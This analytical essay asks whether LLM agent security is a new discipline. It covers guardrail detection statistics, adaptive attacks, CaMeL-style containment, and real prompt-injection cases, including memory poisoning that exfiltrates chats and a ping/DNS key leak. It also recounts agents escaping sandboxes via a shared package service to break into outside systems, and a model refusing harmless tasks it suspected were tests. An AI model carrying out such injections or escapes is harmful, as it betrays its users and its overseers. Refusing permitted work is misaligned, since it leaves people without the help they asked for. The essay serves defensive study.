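Because harmless messages vastly outnumber attacks, even a small false-alarm rate can produce far more false alerts than real ones. If a large company's agents handle a million prompts a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, they receive 100 malicious prompts a day. A guardrail with 99% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 99 of them. It would also flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless prompts, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real.

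If staff spent two minutes on each alert, the reviews would take about 337 hours a day, or 42 people working full time. If the guardrail blocked the prompts instead, it would reject about 10,000 honest requests a day. For half the alerts to be real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.01% without detecting fewer attacks.

False alarms also accumulate within a single document. Some detectors split a long text into overlapping windows and flag the whole text if any window looks suspicious. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) calculates that for a 2,000-word document with 402 windows, a false-alarm rate of 1% per window becomes 1 − 0.99^402, or 98%, for the document. A developer can correct for this by setting a much stricter threshold for each window, but the detector will then miss more attacks.

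### How detectors do on an agent's own traffic

Published accuracy figures are a poor guide to how a detector will perform inside an agent. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, replayed the correct tool calls from two sets of agent tasks without running an LLM. This produced calendar entries, order records and confirmations that certainly contained no attack. Liu then planted known injections in similar outputs and ran fifteen detectors on both kinds, setting each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless outputs. On one set of tasks, AgentDojo, the detectors caught between 0.5% and 82% of the injections.

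The rankings barely carried over from one test to another. PIGuard, a well-known open detector, caught 95% of the injections in an older collection of emails, tables and code, but only 2% of those in AgentDojo. Its developers had trained it on more than a thousand inputs from the older collection. At its default setting, PIGuard gave the harmless confirmation "Password updated." the highest possible score for an attack. The best detector on both agent tests had been trained on agent-style inputs. It caught 82% and 100% of the injections in those tests with almost no false alarms, but only 38% in the older collection. Liu used fixed attacks and treats all these detection rates as upper bounds.

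False-alarm rates were much steadier, and a detector that often flagged harmless outputs in one set of agent tasks usually did so in the other. This makes sense because honest customers don't rewrite their emails to trigger the guardrail. The appliance company could run a detector on last month's messages and get a fair estimate of next month's false alarms. It can't estimate next month's missed attacks this way, since fraudsters will change their wording once the old wording stops working. So ordinary statistical testing can give reasonable assurance about a guardrail's false-alarm rate, but much less about how many attacks it will stop.

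A detector can also score well overall but block many harmless prompts from one kind of user. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that a detector scoring above 0.98 on F1, a common measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms, blocked about a third of harmless prompts on security-related subjects. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to be difficult, so the detector would block a smaller share of ordinary harmless prompts. But they tried every threshold for three detectors they had trained, and none gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 10% or less on the difficult prompts. Adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data nearly solved the problem for prompts written in the same way as the additions, but much of it remained for prompts from public collections.

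Using a much larger model as the guardrail has not removed the trade-off. *SkillHarm* (2026) tested two recent commercial models on 200 recorded agent runs, asking them at each step whether to allow the next action. GPT-5.6 Terra missed 4% to 12% of the successful attacks, depending on the type of attack, but blocked 40% to 42% of the runs in which no attack had succeeded. Sonnet 5 blocked fewer of those runs, 14% to 26%, but missed 36% to 44% of the successful attacks.

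### Attackers who adapt

Early work on image classifiers showed that a defence can pass its designers' tests and fail soon afterwards. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all of which their designers claimed could withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Seven worked largely by disrupting the gradient calculations that attackers use to find misleading images, but the misleading images still existed. The paper's attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the other partly, while staying within the limits that each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

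The other two defences trained the model on attacks generated during training, and they remained partly effective. With the better one, the model still classified 47% of altered images correctly, on a dataset where an ordinary model gets about 95% of unaltered images right. Testing by capable attackers can therefore distinguish partial protection from none. Athalye and colleagues also point out that an attacker has to find only one way past a defence, while its designer has to show that no way exists.

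Nasr and colleagues found the same pattern in twelve LLM defences, which covered four approaches: wording the prompt carefully, training the model on known attacks, filtering inputs or outputs with a separate detector, and hiding a secret signal that an injection would disturb. Most of the original evaluations had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Nasr and colleagues used automated search that adjusted each attack in response to the results, and they also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Against most of the defences, over 90% of their attacks succeeded.

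Two of the results show how little a fixed test can reveal. Marking untrusted text, which Microsoft's researchers had tested in 2024, let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. For a model specially trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% on the fixed test to 96% under adaptive attack. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors and 71% of the time against PIGuard, which perhaps held up better because it flags so much. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

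These attackers had advantages that an ordinary fraudster might lack, including plenty of computing power. Their search against detectors also used each detector's confidence score, which the appliance company would not show to strangers. If the detector is open, though, a fraudster could get round that by downloading it and practising in private. Nasr and colleagues tested whether the defences could be beaten, and did not measure how much effort or computing power an attacker would need. They conclude that detectors are "limited" but "useful", because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

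Other studies reached similar conclusions, though their numbers differ. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites earlier work by Zhan and colleagues, who got past eight defences against indirect injection more than half the time. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an LLM-driven attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks when ordinary application code performed the check.

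An unsuccessful attack is weak evidence too. *RAISED* (2026) describes a training method of the same name and an adaptive attack on its own models, which failed. For most of the models, no attempt scored above zero, so the attacking program could not tell which changes were improvements. The paper does not report this as a success, because the attack had never really got started, and it leaves robustness to adaptive attackers as an open question.

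### The best results so far

The strongest case against pessimism is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a guardrail that stops users from getting detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier that uses very little computation monitors internal activity as the model writes each answer. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that uses more computation. The system then combines the two scores to decide whether to block. Because the first classifier only refers cases onward, its false alarms use extra computing time but don't block honest users.

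In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system recorded its verdicts without acting on them and flagged 0.05% of queries. At a million prompts a day, that would be 500 flags, compared with about 10,000 in the example above. Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to beat it. They found one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to find. A flaw counted as serious if the attack got substantially detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight. An older version of the system had yielded serious flaws nearly four times as often per attempt.

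Anthropic designed this test of its own product, and the test covered an unusually narrow subject. Recognising weapons questions is easier than recognising any malicious instruction in any customer's email. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the testing programme found attacks that worked across a whole range of questions on an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The figures are still far better than those of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated, even though the testers were free to adapt their attacks.

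The hours an expert needs to break a defence are a version of Saltzer and Schroeder's work factor. Safe makers have long rated safes by how many minutes they resist a skilled person with tools, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks AI safeguards in the same way. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that its testers have found broadly effective jailbreaks in every system they examined, but that finding them takes longer than it used to for some models. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months for some models. The comparison with safes holds only until the first success, because a burglar has to spend the same time on every safe, while someone who has found a jailbreak can send it to thousands of people, who can use it until the developer responds.

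Models have also become better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test, 2.0% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

If a defence has no failures in *n* independent tests, the standard calculation puts its true failure rate below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 129 scenarios, that is 2.3%. The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble the tested ones, and an adaptive attacker has every reason to use different ones. The Opus 5 result is good evidence that the model is much harder to attack than its predecessors, but it doesn't show that the problem is solved.

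### A guarantee from random noise

One method does provide a proof about a trained model, and classical security has no real counterpart to it. In randomised smoothing, the company would make many copies of a customer's photograph, add different random noise to each one, run the damage classifier on all of them and take the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker can alter the original photograph without changing that label. With two possible labels, the safe distance is

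$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where σ is the strength of the noise and *p* is the probability that the classifier gives the winning label to a noisy copy. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With more than two labels, the formula is

$$R = \tfrac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where *p_A* belongs to the winning label and *p_B* to the runner-up.

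Suppose that pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1, the noise has σ = 0.5, and the classifier labels 97.7% of the noisy kettle photographs "intact". Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2, so *R* is about 1. The proof works because noisy copies of the original and of a slightly altered photograph are much alike, which limits how many labels an alteration can change. If the fraudster alters the photograph by a distance of 0.5, the classifier still labels at least Φ(2 − 0.5/0.5), or 84%, of the noisy copies "intact". That share could fall to half only at a distance of 1.

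This guarantee is in one way stronger than those of cryptography, because it holds against an attacker with unlimited computing power. It does not depend on how the classifier works inside. The company has to estimate *p* from a sample of noisy copies, so the stated distance has a small chance of being wrong, but the company can calculate that chance and make it as small as it likes.

The guarantee comes with a considerable loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories of photograph, Cohen and colleagues tuned their smoothed classifier for a distance of 1. It classified about 57% of unaltered images correctly, but only about 37% correctly with a guarantee out to that distance. Researchers have since improved on these figures. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes several refinements, along with results on the method's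 limits.

A more basic difficulty is that the guarantee may not cover what the customer cares about. It applies only within a set distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel brightness. At a distance of 1, an attacker can turn one black pixel white, or change 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255. A fraudster who draws a crack on the kettle, or sends a photograph of somebody else's broken one, goes far beyond that. The guarantee also covers only whether the label stays the same, so a photograph that the classifier gets wrong can have a certificate too. The appliance company wants to pay refunds only for damaged kettles, and nobody has found a way to express that as a distance between images. Text is harder still, since a tiny edit such as adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

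Randomised smoothing gives some support to the view that machine-learning security is a separate discipline, because a security engineer would have to learn unfamiliar mathematics to use it or judge a vendor's claims about it. But the result has the classical form of a specification, a mechanism and a proof. Researchers could prove it because they chose a precise enough specification, and the company still lacks the specification it needs.

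### Spam filters, antivirus and intrusion detection

Supporters of the extension view can reply that security teams have always used defences that work only most of the time. Spam filters, antivirus programs and intrusion detection, which watches a network or computer for signs of a break-in, all miss attacks and raise false alarms. Attackers adapt to these defences too. Malware authors can test their programs against antivirus software before releasing them. The false-alarm calculation above is familiar in intrusion detection, and developers of guardrails sometimes borrow from that field. *An Inline Control Architecture for Language Models in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), for example, draws on the intrusion-detection literature for its performance measures.

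The reply is right about measurement, because a security team that knows how to tune an intrusion detector, estimate its false alarm rate and discount a vendor's accuracy figures can apply most of that knowledge to a guardrail.

Machine-learning defences may differ from classical ones in how safely they can be repaired. When antivirus software misses a malicious file, the vendor can add that file's fingerprint to a list with hardly any risk of flagging harmless files. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), researchers retrained a detector on deceptive pop-ups it had been missing. Successful attacks on two kinds of web agent fell from about 90% to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 39% for one agent and 77% for the other. The detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. More careful retraining might do better,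 and antivirus programs that rely on learned patterns face a milder form of the same problem.

The comparison is weakest when the guardrail is the only barrier. Classical filters normally have other protections behind them. A person reads the spam that gets through, and malware that gets past antivirus software still has only the permissions of the user who opened it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* gives model defences a similar supporting role. It accepts that a more robust model reduces the burden on other defences, but holds that security must not depend on the model alone.

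If the appliance company receives 100 malicious emails a day and the guardrail stops 99 of them, the $100 limit in the payment service keeps the expected loss to about $100 a day. A finance manager can budget for that, as shops budget for theft. Without the limit, one email might empty the refund account, and the guardrail's average success rate would offer little assurance. A measured rate is adequate assurance when each failure loses little money and the company can afford a week with more failures than usual.

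Some systems have no such limit. Anthropic's classifiers guard against harmful answers, but once a user has read an answer, no later check can block it. Anthropic also trains its models to decline harmful requests, but that is another learned defence. The case for releasing the model to the public therefore depends heavily on success rates and hours of testing, even though a single failure could be very serious. This comes close to changing the standard of evidence in a way that would count against the extension view. The problem arises mainly where the text itself is dangerous. An agent that issues refunds or sends files causes harm through its actions, which its owner can restrict with ordinary code.

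## Whether classical design can contain a model that is not trusted

The fourth premise in the case for a new discipline is that containing the model by classical means either allows too much harm or makes the system useless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a position paper from May 2026 with later revisions, argues for containing the model the way an operating system contains an unknown program, so that the system stays secure even if the model is faulty, hostile or deceived by an attacker. If this is possible, it matters much less that LLMs can't reliably separate instructions from data or that guardrails miss some attacks.

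### Four classical ideas applied to the support agent

Under this approach, an LLM can only make requests. A reference monitor sits between it and everything it could affect. At the appliance company, the monitor would be a small program that checks each request to look up an order, issue a refund or send a reply. The refund check in the payment service is one part of such a monitor.

The trusted computing base would include the monitor, the policy, the operating system and any records the monitor consults, but not the LLM. The records are easy to overlook, but if the agent can edit the order database, a malicious email could lead it to delete the note that an order has already been refunded, and the monitor would correctly apply its rules to false information. The monitor's code must also withstand deliberately malformed requests, because the LLM might attack the monitor.

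Complete mediation means that the monitor checks every request, whichever route it takes. Suppose a developer gives the agent a web browser for tracking parcels, and the browser is still logged in to the page where managers approve refunds over $100. The agent can then approve its own large refunds without going through the monitor.

These checks control access to data but don't track where the data goes next. The agent is allowed to read Ben's order and allowed to email Ann, so it could email Ben's address to Ann. Information-flow control prevents this by attaching labels to data and updating them as the data moves. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain the usual rules. A confidentiality label lists who may read something. If a system produces a text *z* from *x* and *y*, only people who may read both can read the result:

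$$\mathrm{readers}(z) = \mathrm{readers}(x) \cap \mathrm{readers}(y)$$

Ann and the staff may read Ann's order, and Ben and the staff may read Ben's. Only the staff may read a text based on both orders, so the monitor does not send it to Ann. An integrity label works similarly. It marks anything derived even partly from untrusted data as untrusted. A common policy allows an important action only if the decision to take it depended entirely on trusted data.

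Applied strictly, that policy would block every refund, because the agent decides on refunds after reading strangers' emails. The company would need to exempt small refunds that the payment service can check and have an employee approve the rest. Someone at the company has to choose this compromise before classical design can enforce it.

### Eleven attacks and the principles they violated

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on real products and names the security principles that each product violated. One attack used the "Memories" feature of ChatGPT's Mac app, which stores facts about the user for later conversations. A malicious website or document could get the app to save an instruction there. From then on, the app sent all the user's conversations to the attacker by loading an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's text included in the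 image's web address. The paper identifies three failures. Outside content could change memories that the app trusted, the app could contact any server whether or not the task required it, and it could send private data to a stranger.

Another attack targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The agent asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but not before running `ping`, which tests whether another computer responds. When given a computer's name, `ping` first looks it up in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's address directory, and the query can reach a server run by the domain's owner. An instruction hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and include them in a name under the attacker's domain. The lookup alone leaked the keys. The paper says Claude Code violated secure information flow, and also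 least privilege, because the agent didn't need every command with unrestricted arguments.

Across the eleven attacks, the paper reports eleven violations of secure information flow, six of least privilege and three of complete mediation. It also reports two failures to protect the trusted computing base from tampering and two to allow for human error (the "human weak link").

These counts are rough. The paper mentions least privilege in its discussion of the ChatGPT attack but omits it from the tally. One of the two "human weak link" cases involved a web page that tricked an agent, not a person, into pasting a malicious command into a terminal. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of Johann Rehberger, a co-author of the paper, so the sample may reflect what he tends to look for.

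Explaining an attack by a principle afterwards also doesn't show that a workable control would have stopped it. For a leak from Microsoft Copilot, the paper recommends filtering links and asking for approval when the agent accesses sensitive data, but says that nobody can list every safe web address. For the terminal attack, it proposes stopping the agent from copying commands from the browser without the user's consent. It says this would limit what the agent can do and leave security decisions to users. The analysis is good evidence that security engineers can describe attacks on agents in their existing vocabulary. To show that the controls work, researchers would have to build them and measure how much useful work the agent can still do.

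### How CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind proposed in 2025, is a detailed attempt to build such controls. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes its design, which uses one LLM to plan and another to read untrusted text, an arrangement Willison suggested, and adds labels like those above.

CaMeL assumes that whoever sets the task is trustworthy. At the appliance company that can't be the customer, so suppose the task is the company's own standing instruction to handle each new email. A "privileged" LLM receives this instruction and a description of the tools, but never sees an email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language, perhaps like this:

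```
email = read_email()
order = look_up_order(email.sender)
wants_refund = ask_quarantined_llm("Is this a refund request?", email)
if wants_refund:
    amount = ask_quarantined_llm("How much is requested?", email)
    issue_refund(order, amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs information from the email, the interpreter sends the email to a second, "quarantined" LLM, which has no tools and can only return an answer. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable such as `amount`. The privileged LLM can refer to the variable by name but never receives its content. If an email says to forward another customer's order history, nothing happens, because no line of the program forwards order histories. The attacker can only influence the values of `wants_refund` and `amount`.

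Labels limit the damage that false values can do. Each label records where a value came from and who may read it. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a short policy function that checks the values and their labels, then allows or denies the call. Since `amount` came from a stranger's email, the policy could reject anything over $100 or over the price of the order. A fraudster could still claim $60 for an undamaged kettle, because the program would be working as intended.

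An attacker may also be able to choose among the steps already in the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the same design to agents that work by looking at a screen, and its planner writes out every branch in advance. Misleading content on the screen can still send the agent down the branch the attacker prefers, for example to a malicious website. The paper calls this "branch steering".

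CaMeL's interpreter can also fail to track untrusted influence. Suppose the program sets a refund limit of $100 and lowers it to $20 if the email comes from a new customer. An attacker who falsely claims in the email to be a longtime customer keeps the limit at $100. The interpreter may still label the limit as trusted, because the line that would have lowered it never ran. This is a fairly classical bug, and classical research on information flow suggests how to fix it.

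A more serious problem arises when several agents work together. For *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), one of whom helped design CaMeL, built a system of three agents that each ran it. A user asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applications. The coordinator got the data from a database agent and put the summary into its request to a messaging agent. An instruction hidden in the database therefore reached the messaging agent as part of a trusted request. The messaging agent then wrote a plan that also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider, although no agent had broken its own rules.

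Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and its interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. This is much like a parameterised query. In tests on five models, with 949 attacks on each, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with multi-CaMeL.

### What the protection costs

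The same paper reports how many ordinary tasks agents completed with and without CaMeL when nobody was attacking them. One set of 97 tasks involved email, banking, Slack messages and travel, and another set of 112 involved industrial equipment. In both sets, a coordinating agent delegated work to specialised agents.

| Model | Office and travel tasks, without → with CaMeL | Industrial tasks, without → with CaMeL |
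|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% → 53.6% | 88.4% → 67.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% → 73.2% | 87.5% → 82.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% → 38.1% | 81.2% → 64.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% → 42.3% | 75.9% → 55.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% → 13.4% | 64.3% → 20.5% |

Fable 5's office scores are low partly because it often refused harmless tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect it recognised the setting as a security test. On the 45 tasks without refusals, its success rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

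Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. If an order record shows that the kettle was part of a bundle, an ordinary agent can look up the bundle, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already covers that case. Stronger models tend to write better programs and so lose fewer points, but the pattern is uneven. GPT-5.5 lost 13 points on the office tasks and GPT-4.1 lost 40, but Fable 5 lost 21 on the industrial tasks.

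GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in these tests even without CaMeL, so for that model the tests measured a downside to CaMeL but no benefit. But the tests used a fixed set of attacks, and adaptive attackers have had some success against every leading model in a large public competition. CaMeL is still valuable because its protection doesn't depend on which wordings the testers tried.

These figures also don't reflect any tasks lost to security policies, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with policies on a single-agent version of the office tasks, using a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and it completed 49 of 97 tasks. In 17 cases, both CaMeL and a second checker they had built blocked the plan although there was no attack.

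Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, think such comparisons are unfair to information-flow control. Companies usually have a person approve each important action an unprotected agent takes. A system that can prove some actions safe needs fewer approvals. On AgentDojo, the single-agent test set from which the office tasks come, a basic version of such a system required up to a third fewer approvals without completing fewer tasks. Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policies into account when planning. It cut approvals by up to almost half compared with an earlier information-flow system.

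Prudentia can also ask a person to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But someone who endorses the email without noticing a hidden eleventh item gives that item the same authority as the rest. The calculation assumes that people approve every action in a successful run and doesn't test how carefully they check what they approve.

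### Simpler patterns for narrower agents

Many companies don't need an agent that can plan arbitrary tasks. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs, including the one CaMeL uses. In each, once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker may still do |
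|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The LLM picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan then execute | The LLM fixes its tool calls before reading outside data | Change the contents of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate LLM reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get a wrong answer about the attacker's own document |
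| Dual LLM | One LLM plans, and another reads untrusted text without access to tools | Change the values the second LLM returns |
| Code then execute | The planning LLM writes a program, as in CaMeL | Change values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before writing the reply | Influence the initial choice of action |

One of their case studies is a customer-service chatbot for a furniture shop, which is close to the appliance company's support agent. They suggest the action selector, context minimisation or both. The appliance company could limit the agent to reporting an order's status, opening a refund request, or passing the email to an employee. Customers would have to log in, so nobody could use the agent to return someone else's order. The main drawback is that the agent would mishandle reasonable requests its designers hadn't foreseen.

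They expect planning in advance to lose little for an assistant that manages someone's email and calendar, because an incoming message should rarely decide which actions the assistant takes. A hidden instruction could still change what the assistant writes in a reply it was going to send anyway. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current LLMs can offer any reliable guarantees. So the fourth premise looks false for a refund agent with three actions, and much more plausible for a general-purpose agent.

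### Agents compared with operating systems

Many agents in use have far weaker controls than these designs. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw and three similar agents. OpenClaw is a popular open-source agent that runs on its owner's computer and can install add-ons written by strangers. The paper compares the LLM to an untrusted user, the software that runs it to an operating system's kernel, its tools to system calls, and the text it reads to memory.

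None of the four agents isolated tools or users from each other the way an operating system isolates programs. An operating system gives each program its own memory, so two programs exchange data only through explicit channels. In all four agents, the output of every tool goes into the same text, where it can influence the next tool call.

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks and used ordinary operating-system monitoring to record what each agent did to the computer. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, and 7 worked on Nanobot, a deliberately small agent. On IronClaw, which its developers designed for security, 7 also worked, but another 4 didn't apply because it lacked the relevant features.

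NemoClaw gives the clearest evidence about classical controls because it is OpenClaw running inside a restricted environment. The restrictions stopped five attacks, including theft of stored credentials and changes to the agent's settings. The other 11 attacks still worked, including one that read another user's data. Confinement therefore protected the computer better than it protected users from each other. Protecting users from each other would require separation inside the agent.

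The agents ran with their recommended settings, and a careful administrator could configure them more securely. The tests also don't measure how useful an agent would be if every missing protection were added. Pirch and colleagues conclude that established operating-system techniques could fix many of the flaws, and that using them is better than building new frameworks from scratch. They make an exception for the rule that stops a processor from running data as code, which has no reliable equivalent in an LLM.

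A capable agent may also look for gaps in its confinement without an attacker's help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident at OpenAI in which agents were being trained and evaluated with some safeguards turned off. The agents ran in separate restricted environments but shared a service for downloading software packages. They used it to communicate with each other and reach the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

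The paper explains this as a failure to apply the principles fully. The package service could make requests that nobody checked, and it gave the agents more access than they needed. This explanation is probably right, but almost any escape could be explained the same way afterwards. The incident still shows that containment depends on every shared service, including those nobody thought of as a security boundary. Reviewing every service an agent might use in a large research cluster is much harder than reviewing the appliance company's few connections to its payment system.

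### Problems that the systems approach leaves open

An ordinary phone app has a fixed purpose, so its policy can stay the same for months, but an agent's purpose changes with each request. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a developer who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in one box. The developer then asks for a summary of the issue, which needs different permissions. The system could erase everything the agent has read before writing a new policy, but the agent would lose useful context. If the agent keeps that context, text from the issue might influence the new policy.

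Even a fixed policy can be hard to translate from ordinary language into enforceable rules. In "Don't share sensitive data", for example, what counts as sensitive varies with the situation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a correct translation should permit exactly the same actions as the original instruction in every situation the system could reach. But the original instruction is ambiguous, so any automatic check of the translation will sometimes be wrong. The paper suggests defining the key terms in advance, restricting the language people can use, and limiting how far the translation may differ from the original, and it treats all three as research problems.

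Where to apply the rules can also be unclear. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, but a rule about where it may click does little to define what it may do. One research system, ceLLMate, instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, where a purchase or a deletion is easier to recognise.

Labels also spread too widely, because when an LLM combines several sources, nobody can yet say reliably which ones influenced its output. The safe assumption is that all of them did. If the support agent reads Ann's email, her order and a hundred old tickets from other customers, its reply inherits every restriction on them, and Ann may not be allowed to read it. Before long, nearly everything has the most restrictive label. Proposed remedies include removing a source to see whether the agent's action changes, and tracing influence inside the model, but neither yet gives the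 certainty that a strict rule needs.

Somebody also has to label the data correctly. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes an agent that failed when a user asked for a password-reset link from their mailbox, because it couldn't tell trusted senders from untrusted ones. Letting an LLM assign such labels might help, but according to the paper, this could weaken the guarantee.

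The same difficulty affects policies that LLMs write. An LLM that writes or judges policies behaves unpredictably and has no stated assumption behind it, as cryptography does, so there is no clear basis for a proof. Even Zhang and colleagues, who want agents to follow the 1975 principles, use a learned component to decide how much personal data a task needs, backed by a fixed, rule-based filter in case it makes a mistake.

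### New research within security, or a new discipline

Much of this work uses old ideas. Researchers developed information-flow labels in the 1970s, and labels that spread too far were a familiar problem before LLMs. Classical methods also become easier to apply once an agent's plan is a program. Nikolaou and colleagues use model checking, an established technique that examines every path through a simplified version of a program. It can enforce rules that CaMeL's per-call checks can't express, such as requiring that every incident ticket eventually be resolved or passed on. In their test, model checking caught all seven unsafe plans and a simplified CaMeL caught one, but they had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL couldn't express.

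Turning a vague request into a precise policy is less familiar. Research on it needs people who understand how LLMs interpret language and how their outputs depend on their inputs, as well as people who understand enforcement. Security researchers therefore have a reason to work with machine-learning researchers, and several of these papers already come from mixed groups. This work isn't yet a separate discipline, because ML security specialists have no established solution that other security engineers lack.

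A defender of the extension view could add that human administrators often write bad policies too, and that nobody can prove a policy matches what its author meant. The comparison is fair when the LLM writes the policy before reading anything untrusted, because an attacker then has no chance to cause its mistakes. It is weaker when an agent has to revise its own permissions partway through a task, after reading an untrusted document. An attacker can then try many wordings until one produces a more permissive policy, and strictly enforcing that policy won't help.

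The fourth premise therefore depends largely on how much useful work requires permissions that nobody could have set in advance. The results for CaMeL suggest that stronger models can plan more of their work beforehand, which favours classical containment. But people may also give stronger agents longer and vaguer tasks, where less can be planned. If companies let such agents revise their own permissions in critical systems, with no fixed limit behind them, they would be relying on a measured success rate as evidence that the policy itself is sound. That would change the standard of evidence, even if an ordinary reference monitor enforced those permissions.

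## Which attacks on machine-learning systems occur in practice

The fifth premise in the case for a new discipline is that attackers use routes specific to machine learning, rather than relying only on stolen passwords and unpatched servers. In 2020 the security writer Bruce Schneier predicted that most attackers would keep to the conventional routes, writing in *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* on his website, Schneier on Security, that "insecure software will be the likely attack vector for most ML systems".

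One of Schneier's examples was a stop sign that researchers had altered with stickers so that a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit. Someone who broke into the computer could swap the labels "stop" and "45", and the system would fail even if its model could resist stickers. A thief who could copy a model through carefully chosen queries would also find it easier to copy the file from the server. Schneier compared this to cryptography, where academics have broken many ciphers but attackers usually get around encryption through the surrounding software, networks and people.

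Schneier conceded that someone who attacks a model through its inputs is using it as intended, though for an unintended purpose, and that this is much safer for the attacker than breaking into a network. He added that such attacks might also scale better than hacking computers one at a time. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla had all faced attacks on models in live products in the previous three years, but Schneier did not expect such attacks to become the norm.

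### What Microsoft's testers found

An evaluation inside Microsoft that year partly supported him. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) describe how a team with full access examined deployed ML systems with millions of users. They concluded that the tiny pixel changes most researchers studied were not a significant concern in practice. Most real attackers cannot edit an input so precisely, and they don't have to keep their changes small. The team often traced vulnerabilities to ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. If one model failed to stop an invalid input, the next would process it and behave unpredictably, which could help an attacker work out how the system functioned.

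However, the attacks that Evtimov and colleagues considered more likely were often still attacks on models. These were cruder, but they thought them just as hard to stop. In one published example, researchers projected false stop signs and lane markings onto a road to mislead a self-driving car. Evtimov and colleagues also found it hard to apply basic security practices, such as patching and rejecting invalid inputs, to machine learning. They were more hopeful about Saltzer and Schroeder's work factor, the effort needed to defeat a defence. Even attackers who knew all the code and weights seldom succeeded at the first attempt, so a system could stop responding after several suspicious inputs, as a login page does after several wrong passwords.

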